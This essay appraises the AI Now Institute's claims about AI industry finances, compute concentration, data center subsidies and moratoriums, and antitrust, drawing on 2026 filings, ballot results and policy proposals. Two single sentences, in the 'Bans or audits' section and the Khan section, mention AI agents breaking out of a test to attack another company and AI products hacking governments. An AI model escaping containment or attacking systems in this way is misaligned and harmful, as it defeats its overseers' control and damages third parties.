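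A bigger assumption is that the company would have built the center in Indiana anyway. If it would otherwise have gone to another state, Indiana has given up only tax it would never have collected. The evidence on this conflicts. The Microsoft executive responsible for choosing sites could not think of a decision that had depended on tax incentives, the New York Times reported. But Meta's $10 billion campus in Louisiana was reportedly a "non-starter" without a sales tax exemption. A company negotiating for an exemption has reason to call it essential, so the Microsoft remark is somewhat more believable. Still, at least 32 states offer similar subsidies, so a state that withdraws its own risks losing data centers to them.

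Electricity customers may also have to pay for infrastructure built for data centers that close early or never open. Utilities plan to spend billions of dollars on this infrastructure, but their contracts with large customers set minimum terms that average only two years.

### Is AI a bubble?

*Artificial Power* makes its least cautious claims about the industry's finances. "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon," Brennan and colleagues wrote in June 2025. They reported that Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion and that OpenAI had lost $5 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and they concluded that AI was a bubble.

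Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the same filing, gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for the third. Anthropic went public on November 19, and its closing share price that day valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). This is about 28 times the valuation in the institute's report. The comparison is rougher for OpenAI. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives $100 billion in annualized revenue for the two companies combined by July.

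The claim about profit-making uses was therefore wrong within about a year. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of sales, which also contradicts the institute's statement that AI companies lose money on every user they gain. Anthropic spends the most on developing its next model. In June, Myers West was still telling senators that AI companies subsidize their prices, but Anthropic did not publish these figures until October.

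A bubble can form around a useful product, though. According to the institute's own endnotes, private equity firms bought underused data centers after the dot-com crash of 2000 and sold them at a profit when cloud computing took off a few years later. The original builders were right that people would want data centers, but they built them too early.

The best evidence for a bubble today is the size of the industry's commitments. At the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on infrastructure, including $69.8 billion within twelve months. Its revenue would be about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic must therefore keep growing just to pay for compute, but many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June, its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Growth had slowed by the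 third quarter, and Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), though the total includes some items unrelated to AI. In November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

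Buyers' returns are another reason for doubt. Storm's working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries. About 80 percent of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. That period includes the much weaker models of 2023 and 2024, so the result may understate what companies gain from AI now. But it does little to justify trillions of dollars of construction, and customers who see no return will eventually stop paying.

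Losses from an AI crash would reach people who never bought an AI product. Myers West cites an estimate from Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. She points out that New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans have money in a fund that lent to Meta's Louisiana project. She also estimates that a $1 trillion fall in share prices would cut consumer spending by about $35 billion, which she calls a significant shock. That is less than 0.2 percent of what Americans spend in a year, too little to be a crisis. At the same rate, a $20 trillion fall would cause a crisis by cutting spending by $700 billion, or around 3 percent.

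### Concentration in compute and competition in models

The rise of Anthropic and OpenAI partly undercuts the institute's account of the market. In 2023 the institute expected startups to compete for a Big Tech buyer, but Anthropic sold shares to the public instead. Both companies now buy computing power from several cloud providers, so neither depends on a single supplier.

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the competition. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight field in early December. But a hospital that downloads Kimi still needs chips to run it, and may well rent them from Amazon. Amazon also runs a marketplace that opened with more than 100 models, and it can earn money whichever one a customer picks. Open-weight models therefore threaten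 OpenAI and Anthropic much more than they threaten hyperscalers such as Amazon.

Brennan and colleagues argue that cloud customers find it hard to leave their provider, in response to the objection that renting cloud servers is no more sinister than buying electricity. The consulting firm Deloitte, for example, has a partnership with Google Cloud, so Google's Gemini is the easiest model for it to add to its government contracts. The argument is plausible for consultancies and small software vendors, but less convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are large enough to bargain.

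The claim of concentration is strongest for compute. Anthropic's October filing showed at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI accounting for 82 percent of that. SpaceXAI falls outside the institute's definition of Big Tech, so the group of owners has changed a little but remains very small. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Amazon and Google, as early shareholders, also stood to gain when Anthropic went public.

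*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centers. That would make it less dependent on the hyperscalers, but few other developers could afford to do the same, and the public would have another very large company to deal with.

Officials and economists have reached compatible views. In January 2025, British authorities named Microsoft and Amazon as the dominant cloud companies, and Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. *Concentrating intelligence* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, describes fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale that could concentrate the market later.

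### Can the companies always win if their power is contingent?

Brennan and colleagues write that Big Tech can gamble on AI because "the house always wins". In the same report, they call the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". Both claims could be true if they describe different companies. Hyperscalers have other profitable businesses and can put some data centers to other uses, whereas a developer that runs out of money has few such options.

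The claim that the house always wins was reasonable while Big Tech paid for data centers out of its own revenue. In her June 2026 testimony, Myers West described a riskier arrangement. Large technology companies issued $121 billion of new debt in 2025, and Morgan Stanley expected AI borrowing worldwide to exceed $500 billion in 2026. Some of this debt is held by separate legal entities, off the technology companies' balance sheets. These companies also count on OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for capacity the two developers have ordered years ahead. Myers West warned that this "house of cards" could fall if the developers earn less than expected. Her later account is better supported by the evidence than the earlier claim.

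The institute reconciles the two claims by arguing that the companies win because taxpayers and electricity customers absorb their losses, and that their power lasts only as long as the public agrees to this. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, called for a government backstop for AI investment. Altman distanced himself from the idea after a backlash, but Myers West argues that a bailout is "already underway". Her examples include a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centers.

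These amounts are too small to show that the companies depend on public support to build. Ramzanali puts the capital spending of five hyperscalers at about $700 billion in 2026 alone. The research group Good Jobs First has tracked a little over $6 billion in total data center subsidies to Amazon, and Texas's exemption might have cost the state $1 billion in 2025. A loan to a power company is also not much of a bailout, because the company has to repay it. If every state ended its tax exemptions, the companies would earn less but would probably keep building.

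After a crash, the companies might really need public money. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues that politicians would have good reason to refuse a rescue, because the bailouts after the last financial crisis were so unpopular and many communities already oppose data centers. Until a crash comes, governments have more influence through permits and electricity than through subsidies. Construction is slow even with so much money available. Myers West cites a Financial Times finding that 40 percent of the data centers planned for 2026 are behind schedule.

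## The policies and campaigns meant to change AI's course

In 2023, before it turned to permits and power lines, the AI Now Institute was mainly concerned with the burden of proof. A software company can usually release a product and leave journalists, researchers and regulators to show that it does harm. The institute wanted to put that burden on companies, and took the regulation of finance, food and medicine as models. Nobody can predict which practice will cause the next financial crisis, but after several crises most people accept that banks should have to show they are controlling their risks.

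The comparison works well for narrow products. An employer can test hiring software for discrimination before using it. A general chatbot is harder to test, because regulators agree on measures of a bank's safety, such as its capital, but not on how to measure harm from a product with millions of uses.

In 2023, the institute also prioritized coordinating policies that companies play off against each other, dropping reforms that leave Big Tech's power intact, and using worker organizing as well as legislation. It cited Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit how advertisers track people, as an example of poor coordination. Google presented the plan as a privacy measure, but it could also strengthen Google's position against competitors.

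### How the 2025 tools would work

The AI Now Institute called its 2025 program a "zero-trust" agenda, meaning that officials should not rely on companies' promises. It had developed the principles in 2023 with two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Accountable Tech. The three groups wanted governments to enforce existing laws immediately, write bright-line rules (flat prohibitions or requirements that are easy to apply) and make companies prove at every stage that their systems work and do no harm.

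The proposed prohibitions would bar employers from selling surveillance data about their workers, insurers from using AI to deny health claims, and all companies from using surveillance data to set prices or wages. Suppose a delivery app offers a driver less for a trip because her record shows that she rarely turns work down. If the law only required a risk assessment, the company could commission a study and argue that the average driver is no worse off. Under a ban, a regulator would only need to show that the app used her record to set her pay. The institute and a coalition of other groups proposed this ban in a February 2025 report, which also asked lawmakers to close loopholes. Legislators in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois introduced bills on algorithmic prices or wages that session.

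The institute wants independent oversight to replace a system in which AI companies mostly test themselves. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. A year later they could list activities, such as internal security tests, but could not show that these had reduced any risk. OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, saying the model was not at the frontier. The institute wants outside testers to have a legal right to the information they need, and enforcement agencies to employ their own technical staff. As of January 2025, it knew of only two federal agencies with such staff, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and both have since lost much of it.

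Deletion orders apply when a company has obtained data unlawfully. Erasing the files doesn't remove what a model learned from them, so the company has to delete the model too. The FTC used this remedy against Everalbum, a photo storage app, and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. Both were small products. A court would probably hesitate to order the destruction of a leading language model, which costs far more to train and for which the unlawful data might be a tiny part of the training data.

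Structural separation would bar one company from operating at several levels of the supply chain. Cloud companies could not develop large AI models, and chip designers could not invest in AI developers. Google, for example, would have to separate Gemini from its cloud business. Cloud companies' investments in AI developers would no longer come back to them as cloud revenue, but the developers would lose their richest backers. The institute would also keep model companies out of other AI markets. Depending on how lawmakers drew that line, the rule could prevent Anthropic from carrying out its plan to run its own data centers.

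The Justice Department came close to part of this plan when it asked for limits on Google's AI investments in its case over Google's search monopoly, though it later revised the request. The institute also suggests milder rules that would bar cloud companies from favoring their own products or using customers' data to compete with them.

### Bans or audits

The institute prefers prohibitions to audits partly because an audit needs a regulator with enough staff and expertise to challenge the result, and because large companies can afford to shape the process. It also thinks that no safeguard can address certain harms. For example, it argues that software claiming to read employees' emotions rests on bad science, but it also considers it unethical for an employer to profit from guessing at workers' inner states. An accuracy audit would not resolve the ethical objection, which would apply even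 if the software were more accurate.

But a ban only works on something lawmakers can name in advance. An insurer's software might recommend denying a claim, and an employee might approve the recommendation in a few seconds. To decide whether AI denied the claim, someone would have to inspect the process, which is a kind of audit. Lawmakers banning surveillance pricing would likewise have to decide whether the ban covers supermarket loyalty discounts. And no list of prohibited uses written in 2025 would have included hundreds of AI agents breaking out of a test to attack another company.

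In its roadmap, the institute calls for independent testing throughout a system's life, so it doesn't really reject audits. Its position is most convincing as a proposal to ban uses that would be wrong even if the software worked and to test the rest.

### What unions have won

In July 2025 the institute joined labor, consumer and environmental groups in backing the People's AI Action Plan, a joint statement opposing the Trump administration's approach to AI. Unions have more direct power than most other groups in such coalitions, because employers need union members to come to work.

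The Hollywood strikes of 2023 are the best-known case. Writers and actors walked out partly over studios' plans to use generative AI, and both won contract terms on it. For instance, studios cannot require writers to use AI. Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow who wrote the roadmap's section on labor, says the strikes won "some protection" and thinks they also changed how the public saw the issue.

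Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, halted the rollout of Epic Acuity, a program that underestimated how ill patients were and so recommended too few nurses. Kaiser also had to create a committee to oversee the rollout, which suggests that the nurses won control over the software rather than its permanent removal.

These cases are good evidence that workers can change the terms on which an employer adopts AI. The nurses also had knowledge that the software's buyers lacked, because they could compare its scores with their own patients. A rejected tenant has neither that knowledge nor a union. The cases are much weaker evidence that workers can change how AI is developed, because very few people in the technology industry belong to a union, as Dehlendorf acknowledges.

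### Data centers as the main test

The largest test of the institute's argument has been over data centers. The stated aim of the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, published on April 1, 2026, is to stop, slow and restrict their construction. The toolkit lists state and local measures for organizers and officials, starting with the strongest policy and then giving fallback protections for places where that policy is not feasible. It also rates existing laws from weak to very strong. It presents rules on water, energy and air quality as ways to reduce a data center's effects or to keep it out altogether.

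The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, part of the toolkit, recommends that a local moratorium last at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. One of its models is Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500 square feet.

New York has gone furthest among the states. In May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ruled out a "flat-out moratorium". The legislature passed one anyway in June, but Hochul decided to act on her own, as *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reported on July 14. Her executive order puts a pause of up to a year on new data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, while the state studies their energy use, water use and noise. She then made the pause central to her reelection campaign, according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data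 center pause* (Campbell, 2026).

The legislature's bill would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and require data centers to produce their own power, some of it renewable. It does not cover projects already under construction, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. Hochul had not signed it as of December 2, when Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that it was on its way to her desk. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

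The lower threshold may have a limited effect. In the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, the bill's sponsor counts 28 large data centers waiting to connect to the grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts, or about 346 megawatts each on average. The governor's order therefore probably covers most of the planned demand already. The requirement to produce power would change more, as would putting the pause into law, since a future governor could cancel an executive order on their own.

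After the pause, Hochul wants data centers to supply their own power or pay extra for electricity. Her administration also suggests that they provide $1 million in local benefits per megawatt, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt facility. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the bill. New York has shown that a state can stop construction, but its governor is using the pause to negotiate better terms with data centers rather than to refuse them.

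### The ballot results and who earned them

In August, New York voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one in a Siena University poll. In September, 63 percent told Siena they would not want a data center near their part of the state once the moratorium ended. But when Quinnipiac University asked likely voters in October what mattered most in the governor's race, only 2 percent named data centers.

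On November 3, voters across the country favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected four attempts to rezone land for data centers in Wilmington, Ohio. The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. All six local votes held earlier in the year had also favored limits.

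This record is remarkable, but it is not a national sample. Twenty-one of the 40 results were in Ohio, nine of the measures were not binding, and a question is most likely to reach the ballot where people have already organized around it. The results are also weak evidence of how voters view AI itself, since Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes them to anger over utility costs and pollution. A developer that paid for its own power and kept the air clean might face much less resistance.

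Mahoney also connects the results to Black environmental organizers' years-long fight. Much of the campaign began without the AI Now Institute. Groups in Indiana and Memphis were opposing data centers before its 2025 report, which cites them as examples. In New York, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, thanked Food & Water Watch and a coalition of environmental justice groups. The institute contributed by collecting what these groups had tried, judging which versions were strongest and making them easier to copy. This was useful, but local organizers deserve most of the credit for the bans.

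### What happens to a blocked project

Moratoriums have critics with very different politics. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, written for the Brookings Institution, Turner Lee and West argue that a pause helps only if officials use it to gather data, make companies more transparent and work with those affected. New York's order partly meets this condition because it requires an environmental study. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that will not produce democratic control of AI. The free-market Cato Institute calls moratoriums a "policy sledgehammer" that leaves problems such as resource use unsolved.

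Critics are right that a building permit is a poor tool for governing AI, because it doesn't distinguish between a data center used to screen tenants and one used to help design medicines. Their criticism is weaker when residents want to protect their water or their electricity bills, which a permit addresses directly.

The harder problem, which the institute acknowledges, is that data center projects opposed in one place can move to another. Its toolkit gives the example of a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it still affected the same people's air and water. For this, the toolkit cites a news report on a $20 billion data center that Elon Musk's company xAI planned in Mississippi. In New York, building unions also warned that a moratorium would send data centers elsewhere and lead to job losses, according to Newsday.

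There is little evidence yet on how often this happens. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put a value on the projects that New York halted, but those projects are not necessarily cancelled. The pause is less than five months old, and a developer with land and a place in the grid queue may wait. A developer that moves has to find new land and a new place in a queue, so a refusal can delay a project even if it only displaces it. Each new ban also leaves developers fewer places to go. Campbell reports that at least 15 other states are considering a ban or moratorium. According to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed one only because it lacked an exemption for one approved project.

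The institute's answer is state moratoriums, to stop developers from moving to another county, and a federal one, to stop them from moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. But a national pause could push construction abroad. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* argues that there is no plausible way to keep data centers from spreading, and compares the idea to a difficult billiards shot, in which the government regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to make AI safer. This objection is serious for someone who wants to slow AI worldwide, but it doesn't matter to a town worried about its aquifer.

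The federal government may also try to take the decision away from states and towns. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the Trump administration still opposes strict rules. In September 2026 Trump described opposition to AI and data centers as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to reject any such override and to make clear that the president cannot use emergency powers to set aside local zoning. The institute wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. This position is coherent, but it needs a Congress that shares the institute's aims, and for now the institute's successes depend on Congress leaving the states alone.

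### The People's AI Assembly and the antitrust dispute

On October 19, 2026, the institute and More Perfect Union, a media organization that covers labor, brought these campaigns together at the People's AI Assembly in New York. *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a line around the block that included students, worried parents and some employees of AI companies. The writers Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Karen Hao spoke, as did Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who promised to press Hochul to sign the legislature's bill. He also argued that AI's rapid rollout is not inevitable, according to a summary on the institute's press page.

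Mamdani had already acted on that view in the city's schools. In September he announced a one-year ban on AI chatbots for students through eighth grade, with a few pilot programs for high schools. But he told the audience that all students could benefit from learning to use AI well, so that they stop treating it as "almost divine".

Lina Khan, who had brought institute members into the FTC in 2021, opposed exempting AI companies from antitrust law in her speech. Some in the industry want an exemption so that companies can agree to slow development and improve safety. Khan replied that a company doesn't need an exemption to stop its own products from hacking governments.

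She is right that a company can secure its own systems without asking a competitor. But a company that slows down alone may lose out to rivals that don't. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from jointly limiting what they produce. An agreement among AI companies to delay more powerful models could look very much like such a limit, and it might also protect the largest companies from newcomers.

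The institute's competition policy could make such an agreement harder to reach. Separating cloud companies from model developers would increase the number of independent firms that have to consent. But developers would also lose the cloud companies' funding, which might slow them down even without an agreement.

A law that limited every company equally would avoid the conflict, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also suit the institute's preference for bright-line rules. Without such a law, Congress could still write a narrow exemption that covered safety limits, excluded prices and wages, and let regulators see and cancel any agreement. Khan's objection is much weaker against that kind of exemption than against a general one.
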